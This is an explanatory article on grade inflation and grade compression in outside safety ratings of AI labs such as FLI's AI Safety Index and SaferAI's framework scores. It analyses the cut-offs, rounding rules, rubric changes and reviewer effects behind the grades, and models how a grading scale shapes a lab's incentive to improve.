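# Grade Inflation and Grade Compression in AI Lab Safety Ratings

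## What are lab safety ratings, and what can go wrong with their grades?

An AI lab safety rating is a public assessment, by an organisation outside the company, of how well the company manages the risks of the AI models it develops. A *lab* here is a company that develops the most capable general-purpose AI models, such as OpenAI, Anthropic or Google DeepMind, and a *rater* is the outside organisation. Raters gather evidence, mostly documents that the labs publish, and judge it against a *rubric*, a set of written criteria with weights and a scale. They publish the result as a number, a letter or a label. The risks they consider range from chatbots that harm their users to AI that helps someone build a biological weapon or that its developers can no longer control.

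Most results so far are poor. When almost every lab does badly, whether a rating still gives a lab a reason to improve depends partly on choices the rater made before looking at any evidence, such as the number of grades and the cutoffs between them.

### The raters

The broadest rating is the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), now in its fourth edition. The institute (FLI) is a nonprofit that works to reduce large-scale risks from technology, especially AI. For the July 2026 edition, its staff collected evidence on nine labs under 37 indicators in six domains, including risk assessment, governance and "existential safety". The last of these covers a lab's plans for keeping control of AI that matches or exceeds human abilities. Most of the evidence is public, but FLI also sent the labs a questionnaire, which five returned. Seven outside experts then graded each lab in the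 domains closest to their expertise, and FLI averaged the letter grades on the US university scale, where an A is 4.0 and an F is 0.

SaferAI, a French nonprofit, looks at less and looks at it more closely. Its money comes mainly from Founders Pledge and the investor Jaan Tallinn, according to Chow (2024), in *Some Top AI Labs Have 'Very Weak' Risk Management, Study Finds*. Its researchers now read only a lab's safety framework, the policy in which the lab sets out how it will identify and contain catastrophic risks. Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier AI Safety Frameworks*, scored twelve such frameworks against 65 weighted criteria, on a scale from 0 to 100%. (One of the twelve belongs to the Emirati company G42, and SaferAI had helped to write it, as the researchers disclose.)

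The Foundation Model Transparency Index (FMTI), from Stanford's Center for Research on Foundation Models, measures how much developers disclose about how they build their models, what the models can do and how people use them. The researchers check 100 yes-or-no indicators against public documents and reports from the developers, and the score is the number of yeses. Because the score reflects only disclosure, a lab could in principle do well by describing a reckless practice in full.

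Zach Stein-Perlman launched AI Lab Watch with a post, *Introducing AI Lab Watch*, that described the project as unfunded and "just me". He listed things labs ought to do and gave each lab a percentage for how far it did them, based on public information. The site has not been updated since September 2025.

The four ratings are not independent. FLI takes the indicators and some of the evidence for its safety-frameworks domain from SaferAI, and its record of the labs' safety research builds on AI Lab Watch's. FLI's own panel does all of its grading, though, and the raters do disagree. Stelling and colleagues put Meta a point above Google DeepMind, while FLI and AI Lab Watch both put Google DeepMind well ahead. The researchers say this is because Meta's framework makes more explicit commitments and the other two raters also count things like published research.

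### What the raters expect a grade to do

Max Tegmark, the MIT professor who is FLI's president, said in a December 2024 interview for IEEE Spectrum's article *Leading AI Companies Get Lousy Grades on Safety* that the ratings were meant to give companies an incentive to improve. He compared them to university rankings. A university may resent its ranking and still work to raise it by the following year.

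University rankings are only loosely comparable to FLI's index. A university climbs in a ranking only when another drops, whereas FLI instructs its reviewers to grade against a fixed standard, so all nine labs could rise together. Both publish their results, however. In the announcement of the first edition of the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2024), Tegmark promised the public "a clear picture of where these AI labs stand".

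SaferAI's reasoning is similar but puts more weight on government. Its founder, Siméon Campos, told Chow that the ratings fill a gap as long as governments don't make their own assessments, and that they might put pressure on companies to improve their internal processes. Stelling and colleagues add two mechanisms that don't involve pressure. If one lab already commits to something, others will find it harder to call that commitment impractical. A list of the exact criteria a lab missed also gives its safety staff something to work from. On the index's web page, FLI also publishes recommendations for each lab, which it presents as ways to raise future scores "with relatively modest effort".

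Stein-Perlman was the least confident of the raters. He wrote under the launch post that the original goal of AI Lab Watch "involved getting attention", and by then he had concluded that it was not on track to get any. A year later, in *New scorecard evaluating AI companies on safety* (Stein-Perlman, 2025), he described the site as mostly "a collection of information" and said he did not feel great about the numbers.

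Pressure needs somebody to apply it. For the incentive to work, an audience has to notice the grade and then do something, or threaten to do something, that costs the lab more than the improvement would. Several audiences might:

- **Customers.** A business that builds its product on a lab's model may inherit the model's failures, and some of the legal liability for them.
- **Staff.** Researchers with the skills to work at one lab can usually work at another, and a bad reputation makes hiring harder.
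- **Investors.** A low grade may point to a lawsuit or a regulatory fight that the share price has not yet absorbed.
- **Journalists.** They carry the grade to everyone else. FLI lists the New York Times, the Financial Times and Reuters among the outlets that covered its December 2025 edition.
- **Regulators.** California's law SB 53 requires large developers to publish a safety framework and sets fines of up to $1 million for each violation of it, so an outside reading of which commitments are firm enough to check has an obvious use.

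People who use safety ratings need different things from a grading scale. A customer choosing a supplier wants to see differences between labs. A regulator mostly wants to know whether a lab meets a minimum standard, and cares much less about differences above it. How much any of these users has influenced a lab is a separate, empirical question.

### Five invented labs

When Stein-Perlman posted the 2025 scorecard on the forum LessWrong, one reader asked what scores of 100%, 50%, or 37% were supposed to mean. That is a fair question about any rating, and answering it requires defining some terms.

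The *score* is the underlying number, and the *grade* is the published category it falls in. The *cut-off* is the lowest score that earns a given grade. In the Future of Life Institute's July 2026 edition, Anthropic scored 2.66 and received a C+, because the cut-off for a B- is 2.7. OpenAI scored 2.28 and Google DeepMind scored 2.01, and both received a C, although OpenAI was 0.02 points short of a C+.

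In this example, a rater gives five invented labs a mark out of 25 in each of four areas (testing, security, governance and disclosure) and adds up the marks. Alder is excellent in three areas but has almost no governance. Birch is decent at everything, Cedar is mediocre at everything, Dogwood has poor security, and Elm does very little in any area. The table shows the same marks graded in four ways.

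| Lab | Score out of 100 | Weakest area, out of 25 | Fixed standard | Curve | Pass/fail | Tier |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alder | 66 | 4 | D | A | Pass | None |
| Birch | 61 | 14 | D | B | Pass | Level 2 |
| Cedar | 48 | 11 | F | C | Fail | Level 1 |
| Dogwood | 41 | 6 | F | D | Fail | None |
| Elm | 16 | 2 | F | F | Fail | None |

The fixed-standard column shows *absolute grading*, in which the rater sets the cut-offs in advance (here 90 for an A, 80 for a B, 70 for a C and 60 for a D), so every lab could pass or every lab could fail. Under *curved grading*, a lab's grade depends on how it compares with the others. The simplest curve gives the best lab an A and the worst an F, whatever their scores, so Alder gets an A with a score of 66 out of 100. If Elm went out of business, Dogwood would become the worst lab and drop from a D to an F, even if its own score stayed the same.

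*Pass/fail* grading has one cut-off and two outcomes. With the pass mark at 50, Cedar fails by two marks and Elm by 34, but both get the same published result.

A *tiered scheme* has ordered levels, each with stated requirements. Here, Level 1 requires at least 10 marks in every area, Level 2 at least 14 and Level 3 at least 20. Alder has the highest score in the class but reaches no level because it scored 4 for governance. The other three columns use *compensatory scoring*, in which a strong result in one area offsets a failure in another, so Alder's testing and security marks hide its low governance mark.

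The real raters mostly grade against a fixed standard and let strengths offset weaknesses. FLI averages its six domains, so Anthropic gets a C+ overall despite a D+ for existential safety. SaferAI takes weighted averages of scores measured against a standard adapted from aviation, nuclear power and other high-risk industries. Stelling and colleagues call that standard aspirational and expect low scores, since those industries took decades to reach it. On SaferAI's scale, the LessWrong reader's 37% would mean a lab is a bit over a third of the way to what a mature high-risk industry would put in writing.

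Two things can go wrong with a set of grades, and people often confuse them. *Grade compression* happens when grades bunch in a narrow part of the scale, so that they no longer distinguish one lab from another. The fixed-standard column already shows this at the bottom of the scale, where Cedar and Elm both get an F even though Cedar's score is three times Elm's. Compression can happen anywhere on the scale. For example, five scores between 70 and 79 would produce five Cs.

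*Grade inflation* is a rise in grades over time without a matching improvement in the practices behind them. Suppose the five labs start writing the kind of documents the rater likes, change nothing else, and each gain 20 marks. On the fixed standard, they now get two Bs, two Ds and an F, and their practices look better than they are. On the curve, their letters stay the same. A curve hides any change that raises all the labs' marks equally, whether it is inflation or real improvement.

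Inflation and compression can each occur without the other. The original class had compression and no inflation, and the inflated class is better spread out than before. But if inflation continues for a few more years and the scores reach 97, 95, 93, 92 and 90, all five labs will have an A. The usual remedy is *re-baselining*, which means resetting the standard or the cut-offs, typically because too many labs have reached the top. If the rater moves the cut-off for an A from 90 to 95, Alder and Birch keep their A and the other three drop to a B.

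### Three reasons a grade can change

A headline about Cedar's drop from A to B would probably be misleading, since Cedar's practices didn't change. A grade can change because the lab's practices, the rubric, or the judges changed, and only the first is a change in the lab itself.

Raters who work from public documents see a lab's paperwork more than its practice. The Future of Life Institute concedes that its evidence makes it hard to tell poor transparency from poor safety work. A lab will gain marks for writing up something it has done for years, and also for writing down a promise that it later breaks. For example, Stelling and colleagues note that Elon Musk's company xAI committed in its framework to share evaluation results, then released its model Grok 4 without a model card, the customary safety documentation.

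SaferAI's ratings show how changing a rubric makes scores hard to compare over time. In October 2024 its researchers considered everything a lab had published and marked it out of five. Anthropic came first with 2.2, labeled "moderate". In July 2025 TIME reported that Anthropic had come first again, with 35%, and that no company had done better than "weak". Google DeepMind's score had also fallen. Between the first ratings and the later ones, SaferAI had narrowed its evidence to the frameworks alone, partly so that labs that publish a great deal would not have an advantage, so the lower scores don't necessarily mean the labs got worse. Campos said Google scored low because it does some good safety research but makes few solid commitments in its policies, which fits the narrower rubric. He also criticized Google's conduct in releasing its Gemini 2.5 model without safety information. The published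 scores don't show how much of the fall came from the new rubric and how much from the labs' conduct. A rater could find out by marking last year's evidence with this year's rubric and publishing both results.

FLI's rubric also changes, though less. Of the 37 indicators in July 2026, 35 carried over from the previous edition. The two new ones, on major safety incidents and military use of AI, both went into the Current Harms domain, so a lab could now lose marks there for an old defence contract.

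The judges matter more at FLI than elsewhere, because the institute sets no fixed weights within a domain and lets each reviewer decide what counts most. One new member, Robert Trager of Oxford, joined the panel of seven for the July 2026 edition. If all seven reviewers graded every domain and a newcomer graded one full letter lower than the person they replaced, every lab's score would drop by a seventh of a point, or 0.14, nearly half the distance between a C+ and a C. In practice reviewers grade only some of the domains, so one replacement can count for more in a single domain. There is no evidence that Trager is harsher than anyone else, but outsiders cannot check because FLI keeps individual grades confidential. OpenAI's grade fell from C+ to C in the July 2026 edition, with a score 0.02 below the cut-off. A difference that small could easily come from the panel or the two new indicators,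 with no change at OpenAI.

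## What have the grades given to AI labs looked like so far?

No lab has received an overall grade above a C+ in four editions of the Future of Life Institute's index. The first edition, *FLI AI Safety Index 2024* (2024), covered six labs, and by July 2026 the index covered nine. The table gives each lab's letter grade and score in every edition, and its last two rows show how much of the rating itself changed between editions.

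| Lab | December 2024 | Summer 2025 | Winter 2025 | Summer 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | C (2.13) | C+ (2.64) | C+ (2.67) | C+ (2.66) |
| OpenAI | D+ (1.32) | C (2.10) | C+ (2.31) | C (2.28) |
| Google DeepMind | D+ (1.55) | C- (1.76) | C (2.08) | C (2.01) |
| Meta | F (0.65) | D (1.06) | D (1.10) | D+ (1.32) |
| Z.ai (formerly Zhipu AI) | D (1.11) | F (0.62) | D (1.12) | D- (0.88) |
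| Alibaba Cloud | – | – | D- (0.98) | D- (0.87) |
| xAI | D- (0.75) | D (1.23) | D (1.17) | F (0.65) |
| DeepSeek | – | F (0.37) | D (1.02) | F (0.47) |
| Mistral | – | – | – | F (0.33) |
| *Average of the six labs in all four editions* | 1.25 | 1.57 | 1.74 | 1.63 |
| *Indicators* | 42 | 33 | 35 | 37 |
| *Reviewers* | 7 | 6 | 8 | 7 |

Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind have taken the top three places every time, with Anthropic first. The order below them keeps changing. DeepSeek went from an F to a D and back to an F within a year.

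### From a reviewer's letter to a published grade

Staff at the Future of Life Institute (FLI) compile the evidence into a set of grading sheets for each domain, with a short description of what each letter should mean. In the 2024 sheet for risk assessment, a C meant a serious effort "with notable limitations" and an F meant the lab had not seriously engaged. Each reviewer gives every lab one letter in each domain they grade, and FLI converts the letters to numbers and averages them to get a domain score. The overall score is the plain average of the six domain scores.

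In Winter 2025, the Future of Life Institute gave Anthropic domain scores of 3.18 for risk assessment, 2.43 for current harms, 2.65 for safety frameworks, 1.22 for existential safety, 2.82 for governance and 3.74 for information sharing. The average of the six is 2.67.

FLI rounds down when it converts the number back into a letter. A B- is worth 2.7 and a C+ is worth 2.3, so every score from 2.30 to 2.69 earns a C+, including Anthropic's 2.67.

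FLI's practice of rounding down has a surprisingly large effect on the headlines. If it rounded to the nearest letter instead, the nine labs in Summer 2026 would have received, in order, B-, C+, C, D+, D, D, D-, D- and F. Anthropic would have had a B- for three editions in a row, and only Mistral would have failed. Under the actual rule three labs failed, partly because an F covers everything below 0.7, a band nearly twice as wide as the next widest. Neither rule is wrong, but the result that no lab scored above a C+ depends on the cut-offs as well as on the labs.

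### Have the grades risen?

Grades fell between the two most recent editions. The eight labs that appear in both averaged 1.56 in Winter 2025 and 1.39 in Summer 2026, and only Meta improved. xAI, which lost 0.52, and DeepSeek, which lost 0.55, account for about four fifths of the fall. The top three labs lost 0.04 on average.

A fall in grades would roughly fit the reviewers' comments. In the Future of Life Institute's Summer 2026 edition, the panel argued that companies were moving backward in several respects. Its main complaint was that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all weakened or dropped earlier pledges to unilaterally pause development if their models became too dangerous.

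Still, some of the individual drops are hard to interpret. Risk assessment has the same six indicators in both editions, yet Z.ai's grade in that domain fell from 1.50 to an F (below 0.7). In Winter 2025 the Future of Life Institute's reviewers had praised Z.ai as the only company that let outside evaluators publish their results uncensored. The domain covers each lab's current flagship model, so a lab that documents its tests on one model and says little about the next will lose marks. A stricter panel would also produce such a drop.

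The six labs graded in all four editions averaged 1.25 in December 2024 and 1.74 a year later, then fell to 1.63. (The Foundation Model Transparency Index also rose and then fell.) The first-year rise of about half a point is large, since neighbouring letter grades are 0.3 or 0.4 apart, and it may be grade inflation.

Much of the rise in grades comes from a single domain, which the Future of Life Institute (FLI) first called transparency and later called information sharing. Between December 2024 and Summer 2025, Anthropic's score in this domain rose from 1.63 to 3.70, a D+ to an A-. OpenAI went from 0.88 to 3.00 and Google DeepMind from 1.13 to 3.00. Labs rarely become that much more transparent in seven months, and the domain's criteria had also changed. In 2024 it included lobbying on safety regulation, and reviewers marked OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta down for opposing such laws.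 For the next edition, FLI moved lobbying into the governance domain and added items that were easier for some labs to satisfy, such as publishing a description of how a model should behave.

FLI also dropped a penalty it had applied in 2024, which lowered a lab's transparency grade by one step if the lab did not engage with FLI's 85-question survey. One step is 0.3 or 0.4 points in a single domain, so dropping the penalty explains only a little of a two-point jump.

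This one domain produced about half of the rise across the six labs between the first two editions (0.17 of 0.32 points) and about two thirds of Anthropic's rise. Most of Anthropic's movement from a C to a C+ came from FLI rearranging its indicators, though a reader might reasonably have concluded that the company had become safer.

Some of the rise reflected changes at the labs. Meta and xAI had no safety framework in December 2024, and each scored 0.35 in that domain. By Summer 2025 both had published one, though xAI's was a draft, and both scored 1.5. Publishing a framework is the kind of step the index is meant to reward, although it may not change a lab's behaviour much.

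The top score has hardly moved since Summer 2025, going from 2.64 to 2.67 to 2.66. If grades were inflating steadily, the top score should have risen too.

### How bunched are the grades?

Compression was worst in Winter 2025, when the bottom five labs (xAI, Z.ai, Meta, DeepSeek and Alibaba Cloud) scored between 0.98 and 1.17. Four received a D, and Alibaba Cloud received a D- despite scoring only 0.04 below DeepSeek. The overall grades were almost no help in choosing among the five.

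By Summer 2026 the same five labs' scores ranged from 0.47 to 1.32, a spread of 0.85, and their letter grades were D+, D-, D-, F and F. The gap between this group and the top three also narrowed, because Meta's rise cut Google DeepMind's lead over the best of the five from 0.91 points to 0.69.

Compression eased, mostly because xAI and DeepSeek did much worse. Wider spacing is only useful if it reflects differences in safety, and part of it may instead reflect which companies answered FLI's survey. Meta answered for Summer 2026 after skipping the survey in both 2025 editions, while xAI failed to answer for the first time since the index began. Answering the survey is one of ten indicators under information sharing, where Meta rose from a D- to a D+ and xAI fell from a C to a D.

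The survey matters in other domains too, because it supplies evidence that labs don't publish. In Winter 2025, xAI had no public whistleblowing policy, and the Future of Life Institute relied on xAI's survey response for details of who ran investigations and how the company protected staff who raised concerns. xAI got a D in governance in that edition and an F in the later one, when it didn't respond to the survey. The published results don't show how much of the drop came from worse practices and how much from missing information, although a lab that stops answering questions about safety has arguably earned some of the penalty.

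No lab has scored above 2.67 overall on a scale that goes up to 4.3, so nearly the top two fifths of the scale has never been used for an overall score. Labs have scored higher in single domains, such as Anthropic's A- for information sharing in both 2025 editions.

Grades are most compressed in existential safety. In Summer 2026, six of the nine labs received an F and none did better than a D+. In Winter 2025, five of eight received an F, with numerical scores ranging from 0.00 (DeepSeek and Alibaba Cloud) to 0.40 (xAI). The letter grade hides these small differences, which may not matter much to a customer but would matter to a lab that had done its first work in the area and wanted some credit for it.

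### What the letters hide

OpenAI's grade fell from a C+ to a C in Summer 2026 because its score dropped by 0.03, from 2.31 to 2.28. Google DeepMind's score fell by more than twice as much, from 2.08 to 2.01, but its grade stayed at C. The results table in the Future of Life Institute's report gives OpenAI a C, but the text beside it lists the same 2.28 score as a C+.

A single reviewer could have caused OpenAI's entire 0.03 drop. In Winter 2025, a domain score needed grades from at least three reviewers. If three people grade a domain and one lowers OpenAI's grade by two steps, such as from a C+ to a C-, the domain score falls by about 0.2 and the overall score by about 0.03, even if no other reviewer changes a grade.

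The two new indicators are a less likely cause, because they are in the current harms domain, where OpenAI's grade rose from a C- to a C. Its grades fell in risk assessment (from a B to a C+), governance (C+ to C) and information sharing (B to B-).

Anthropic's score hides more movement than OpenAI's does. It changed by 0.01 between the two editions, which looks like a lab standing still, and yet all six of its domain letters changed:

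- Risk assessment fell from a B to a C+.
- Information sharing fell from an A- to a B+.
- Current harms rose from a C+ to a B-.
- Safety frameworks rose from a C+ to a B-.
- Existential safety rose from a D to a D+.
- Governance rose from a B- to a B.

Anthropic's risk assessment score fell by at least 0.48 points, from 3.18 to somewhere in the C+ range, which ends below 2.7. Improvements in four domains and declines in two cancelled out, leaving the overall grade unchanged. Someone at Anthropic who wanted to know whether the past six months' work had helped would have to look at the domain grades instead of the overall one.

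### Anthropic's B- for its safety framework

The rise in Anthropic's grade for safety frameworks is the closest thing in the record to grade inflation. The grade has gone up in every edition, from 1.67 (D+) to 2.15 (C), 2.65 (C+) and then B-. In the edition where the company received the B-, reviewers also criticised it for weakening its framework.

Earlier versions of Anthropic's safety framework, the Responsible Scaling Policy, committed the company to pausing unilaterally when it could not contain a model's risks. From version 3.0, Anthropic says only that it will consider a pause, depending on what its competitors are doing. One reviewer wrote that this change had "undermined safety frameworks across the board", and FLI's first recommendation to Anthropic is to reverse it.

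Anthropic's grade may have gone up because of only a tiny rise in its score. A B- starts at 2.7 and Anthropic was already at 2.65, so it needed only 0.05 more, though it could have gained as much as 0.34 and still received a B-.

Anthropic had also expanded its documents. According to the Future of Life Institute's evidence sheets, in March 2026 it had a second document, the Frontier Compliance Framework, which covers cyberattacks and large-scale manipulation and defines the risks as more than 50 deaths in a single incident or a billion dollars of damage. Anthropic now publishes risk reports every three to six months, some with outside review. If a comparison with competitors is a major factor in a decision to go ahead with a model, the company's board and its Long-Term Benefit Trust, a separate oversight body, must approve the decision. Reviewers called the documents, taken together, the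 most detailed of any lab's.

Some of those additions may reflect legal requirements more than Anthropic's own initiative. The 50-death and billion-dollar figures match the definition of catastrophic risk in California's SB 53, and the compliance framework calls them statutory thresholds. It's debatable whether a lab deserves extra credit for doing what the law requires, but a rater that measures practice probably should give it.

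The panel also changed. Two of the eight reviewers from Winter 2025, Dylan Hadfield-Menell of MIT and Jessica Newman of Berkeley, no longer appear in Summer 2026, and Robert Trager joined. If either had graded Anthropic's framework slightly below the average, their departure alone could have raised the 2.65 past the grade cutoff, though nobody outside FLI can test this.

OpenAI's scores for safety frameworks give a rough idea of how far these grades drift when a lab's framework stays the same. OpenAI last updated its Preparedness Framework in April 2025, while the Future of Life Institute was still collecting evidence for its Summer 2025 edition. The institute gave OpenAI 2.0 in that edition and 2.55 in the Winter 2025 edition, though the dates suggest that reviewers were grading the same text both times.

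DeepSeek is an even clearer test because it has never published a framework, yet its score in this domain rose from 0 in Summer 2025 to 0.55 in Winter 2025. Scores can also drift downward. xAI's framework dates from August 2025, before FLI finished collecting evidence for the Winter 2025 edition. xAI scored 1.50 in that edition and then a D, which means less than 1.3.

Changes in the review process explain part of the upward drift. The panel grew from six to eight between the two 2025 editions, and FLI began giving reviewers a summary of the relevant Chinese rules and of the European Union's code of practice for AI developers. Reviewers may have credited DeepSeek for commitments it had signed or for obligations under Chinese law. If a grade can move by 0.2 or 0.5 while the document stays the same, Anthropic's rise of between 0.05 and 0.34 is weak evidence that its framework improved, and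 equally weak evidence that the reviewers became more lenient.

Generally lenient grading seems unlikely, because other labs did worse in the same domain at the same time. Google DeepMind fell from a C+ to a C, xAI fell, and OpenAI stayed where it was. Reviewers said all three leading labs had backtracked on pausing, but the other two labs' grades did not rise. Most plausibly, enough reviewers thought Anthropic's additions outweighed the lost commitment. Compensatory scoring allows a lab to go up a grade this way even if it weakens its most important promise. Whether the additions should have outweighed the commitment depends on how much a unilateral pause is worth compared with better threat models and more frequent reports, which FLI leaves each reviewer to judge.

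### SaferAI's scores, and a rubric with much higher ones

SaferAI's ratings have also stayed low, though the rubric change described earlier makes them hard to compare over time. Anthropic scored 2.2 out of 5 in October 2024 and 35% in July 2025. The earlier score converts arithmetically to 44%, but the nine-point difference does not reliably measure a decline.

SaferAI's scores for the labs' frameworks run from 8% to 35%, with a median of 18%. They are fairly spread out, with the best about four times the worst, but all of them are low. A lab that copied every good practice in its competitors' frameworks would still fall well short of full marks.

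In July 2025, SaferAI and the Future of Life Institute (FLI) graded Anthropic's safety framework differently on much the same evidence. For its safety frameworks domain, FLI used SaferAI's analysis of the documents, organised under SaferAI's four headings: risk identification, analysis, treatment and governance. FLI's panel gave Anthropic a 2.15, a C, while SaferAI gave it 35% and called that weak. FLI attributes the difference to the weights its reviewers applied, and one reviewer reported putting more emphasis on treatment and governance than on identifying risks.

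Weights probably explain only part of the difference between SaferAI's and FLI's grades. SaferAI's researchers score a framework criterion by criterion, and a missing item lowers the score whether or not any AI lab has it. An FLI reviewer reads the same analysis and picks a letter, and it is hard to grade several labs in a row without forming a sense of what a decent one looks like. FLI also coloured some cells in its 2024 grading sheets to show which labs were best and worst in class, which probably made the comparison harder to ignore.

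Scores are much higher when the rubric measures whether labs have kept their own promises. In 2023, AI companies made voluntary commitments to the White House, such as testing models before release, reporting their limitations and developing ways to label AI-generated content. *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2025) scored 16 companies' public behaviour against a rubric based on those commitments. OpenAI came first with 83%, and the average was a little over half.

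That average is higher than the best score on SaferAI's percentage scale, even though it includes companies such as Adobe and Salesforce that are not known as leaders in AI safety. The companies that signed had agreed to the wording, so they thought they could meet the standard, whereas no lab had agreed to SaferAI's. In the summer of 2025, OpenAI could truthfully have advertised its 83% on one scorecard while the Future of Life Institute was giving it a C.

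In the same study, most companies scored very poorly on protecting model weights, the files that contain a trained model and that a thief could copy. The average was 17%. Wang and colleagues gave companies no credit where they found no public evidence. FLI considers this kind of security critical but leaves labs' spending on it out of the index because they rarely disclose it. Both are defensible ways to handle missing information, but the first lowers a company's score while the second doesn't affect it, even if the company's security is the same.

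## When does a grading scale give a lab a reason to improve?

Even if a better grade would be worth more to a lab than the work needed to earn it, the lab has a reason to do that work only if the work has a decent chance of raising its grade. That chance depends heavily on where the lab already sits on the scale. A small model shows how, and economists who study exams and product labels have worked out what happens under other assumptions.

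### One lab and one cut-off

Suppose a lab would score s next time if it changed nothing. Effort e, measured in score points, raises its score to s + e and costs C(e). Each extra point costs more than the one before, because the lab makes the easiest improvements first. Crossing a cut-off is worth V to the lab, in customers, recruits or avoided bad press.

If the rating involved no luck, the lab would either do exactly enough to reach the cut-off or do nothing, because anything in between costs money without changing the grade. Suppose V is 1 and the cost is 10e². Closing a gap of 0.05 points costs 0.025 and closing a gap of 0.30 costs 0.90, so the lab would close either gap. Closing a gap of 0.35 costs 1.23, which is more than the better grade is worth, so the lab would do nothing. The widest gap a lab will close, here about 0.32 points, is its *reach*. Reach grows with V and shrinks as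 effort gets more expensive.

The return on effort is highest just below a cut-off, but the labs that do the most work are a little further down, near the lowest score from which the cut-off is still within reach. Labs below that score make no effort. A lab that has just crossed a cut-off also makes none, unless the next one is within reach.

Real ratings do involve luck. Suppose the published score is s + e plus a random error whose typical size (its standard deviation) is σ. The lab's expected benefit is then a sum over all the cut-offs c on the scale:

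B(e) = Σ V × P(s + e + error ≥ c)

The lab keeps working as long as a little more effort adds more to B than to C. If the errors follow a bell curve, a little more effort adds

B′(e) = (V / σ) × Σ φ((c − s − e) / σ)

where φ is the height of the standard bell curve. That height is 0.40 for a lab exactly on a cut-off, 0.05 for a lab two standard deviations away and 0.004 for a lab three away. The incentive therefore fades quickly with distance. It fades on both sides, because a lab slightly above a cut-off now has something to lose. A bad draw could cost it a grade, so it has a reason to build up a margin.

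### The nine labs in July 2026

Since FLI keeps individual grades confidential, outsiders can only guess at the error in its index. If each reviewer's grade typically differs by half a point from the one the average expert would give, and four reviewers grade each of the six domains, the average of those 24 grades has an error of about 0.1 points.

That guess assumes the reviewers' errors are independent, which they probably aren't. A reviewer who is harsh in one domain is likely to be harsh in others. Grades for whole domains also drift, as OpenAI's safety-framework grade did by 0.55 points. Swings of about that size in all six domains would put the error nearer 0.2.

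The table applies the model to the scores in the Future of Life Institute's Summer 2026 edition. The last three columns show the expected number of grade steps a lab would gain by raising its overall score by 0.1. A value of 1 means the lab is certain to end one step higher than it otherwise would have, and 0.39 means it has roughly a 39% chance of doing so.

| Lab | Score | Short of next grade by | Same gap, in domain points | Steps from +0.1, no error | Error of 0.1 | Error of 0.2 |
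|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 2.66 | 0.04 | 0.24 | 1 | 0.39 | 0.30 |
| OpenAI | 2.28 | 0.02 | 0.12 | 1 | 0.37 | 0.29 |
| Google DeepMind | 2.01 | 0.29 | 1.74 | 0 | 0.35 | 0.33 |
| Meta | 1.32 | 0.38 | 2.28 | 0 | 0.31 | 0.28 |
| Z.ai | 0.88 | 0.12 | 0.72 | 0 | 0.34 | 0.33 |
| Alibaba Cloud | 0.87 | 0.13 | 0.78 | 0 | 0.33 | 0.33 |
| xAI | 0.65 | 0.05 | 0.30 | 1 | 0.39 | 0.27 |
| DeepSeek | 0.47 | 0.23 | 1.38 | 0 | 0.09 | 0.14 |
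| Mistral | 0.33 | 0.37 | 2.22 | 0 | 0.00 | 0.06 |

Anthropic needs 0.24 more points in total across the six domains to reach a B-. With four reviewers per domain, raising three or four letter grades by one step would be enough. If the rating had no random error, that improvement would guarantee a B-. With an error of 0.1, Anthropic already has a 34% chance of a B- without improving, and the extra 0.24 points raise the chance only to 50%. That gain of 16 percentage points is about a sixth of the gain without error. For a 90% chance, Anthropic would need about 1.0 more domain points, or four times as much improvement.

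(Its position is even murkier than that, because the 2.66 includes an error too. Anthropic doesn't know its true s, and the gap between two editions contains two draws of luck.)

Mistral is 0.37 short of a D-, and would need about 2.2 more domain points to close the gap. If the error is 0.1, its chance of getting a D- by luck is about 1 in 9,000. Gaining 0.24 domain points, which would help Anthropic, raises that chance only to about 1 in 2,000. If the error is 0.2, the same gain raises Mistral's chance from 3% to 5%. Random error weakens the incentive for a lab right beside a cut-off and creates a small one for a lab far away. A rater shouldn't add randomness on purpose, since people have less reason to care about a grade that is partly random.

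Mistral has little incentive to improve mainly because the F band is so wide, and only partly because it is last. Meta is slightly further from its next grade than Mistral is, but it has just cleared the cut-off for a D+ and has a reason to improve to keep that grade. If scores have an error of 0.1, seven of the nine labs get about the same reward for an extra 0.1 points, because FLI's scale has a cut-off every 0.3 or 0.4 points and almost any lab is near one. DeepSeek and Mistral are the exceptions because there are no cut-offs within the F band.

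The number of cut-offs matters for the same reason. Suppose that climbing the whole scale from F to A+ is worth W to a lab, however the rater divides it, and that the error is 0.1. If FLI published only pass or fail, with the pass mark at 2.0, an extra 0.1 points would be worth 0.32W to Google DeepMind and almost nothing to the other eight labs. With FLI's twelve cut-offs, it is worth about 0.03W to each of seven labs. If the audience read the decimals instead of the letters, every hundredth of a point would be a cut-off, and the same improvement would be worth 0.023W to all nine, including Mistral. FLI does publish the decimals, but the people who matter to a lab may not read them.

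The model's weakest assumption is probably that every lab needs the same effort to gain a point. Mistral may well gain its 2.2 points with less effort than Anthropic gains its 0.24, since Anthropic already has most of the easy points. Meta and xAI each gained 1.15 points in the safety-frameworks domain by publishing a first framework, which is also FLI's first recommendation to Mistral. Two gains of that size would take Mistral roughly to the D- threshold.

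### How high to set the bar

A school diploma is a grading scale with a single cut-off. Costrell (1994), in *A Simple Model of Educational Standards*, asked how hard it should be to earn one. Students in his model trade free time against future wages. Employers see only whether somebody graduated, so every graduate earns a wage equal to the standard, and everyone else earns what a person who made no effort can produce. Each student therefore has a highest standard they would bother to meet. If the school raises the standard, students who still meet it work harder, while those on the margin stop trying.

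In an invented example of the trade-off, nine labs would do up to 1 through 9 units of safety work to meet a standard, and a tenth would do up to 30. Each lab does just enough to meet the bar, or nothing if the bar is above its limit. If the rater sets the bar at 6, five labs meet it and the total amount of safety work is 30. If the rater raises the bar to 7, four labs do one unit more, but the lab with a limit of 6 drops to zero, so the total falls to 28. Costrell's rule for the best standard generalizes this calculation: a rater should keep raising the bar until the extra work from labs that still clear it no longer makes up for the work lost from those that quit. A rater who cares most about the weakest performers will stop earlier.

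Costrell notes that with luck added, a student's effort still rises with the standard up to a point and then drops suddenly.

He also compared the diploma with exact information, where employers see how much each student learned. If a lab's reward rises in proportion to its score and its cost rises with the square of its effort, it will do half the most it would be willing to do for a pass. The ten labs then do 37.5 units in total, compared with 30 under the best possible pass mark. The five weakest labs do some work instead of none, and the strongest does 15 units instead of 6. The four in the middle do less than before because they no longer have to reach 6 to pass.

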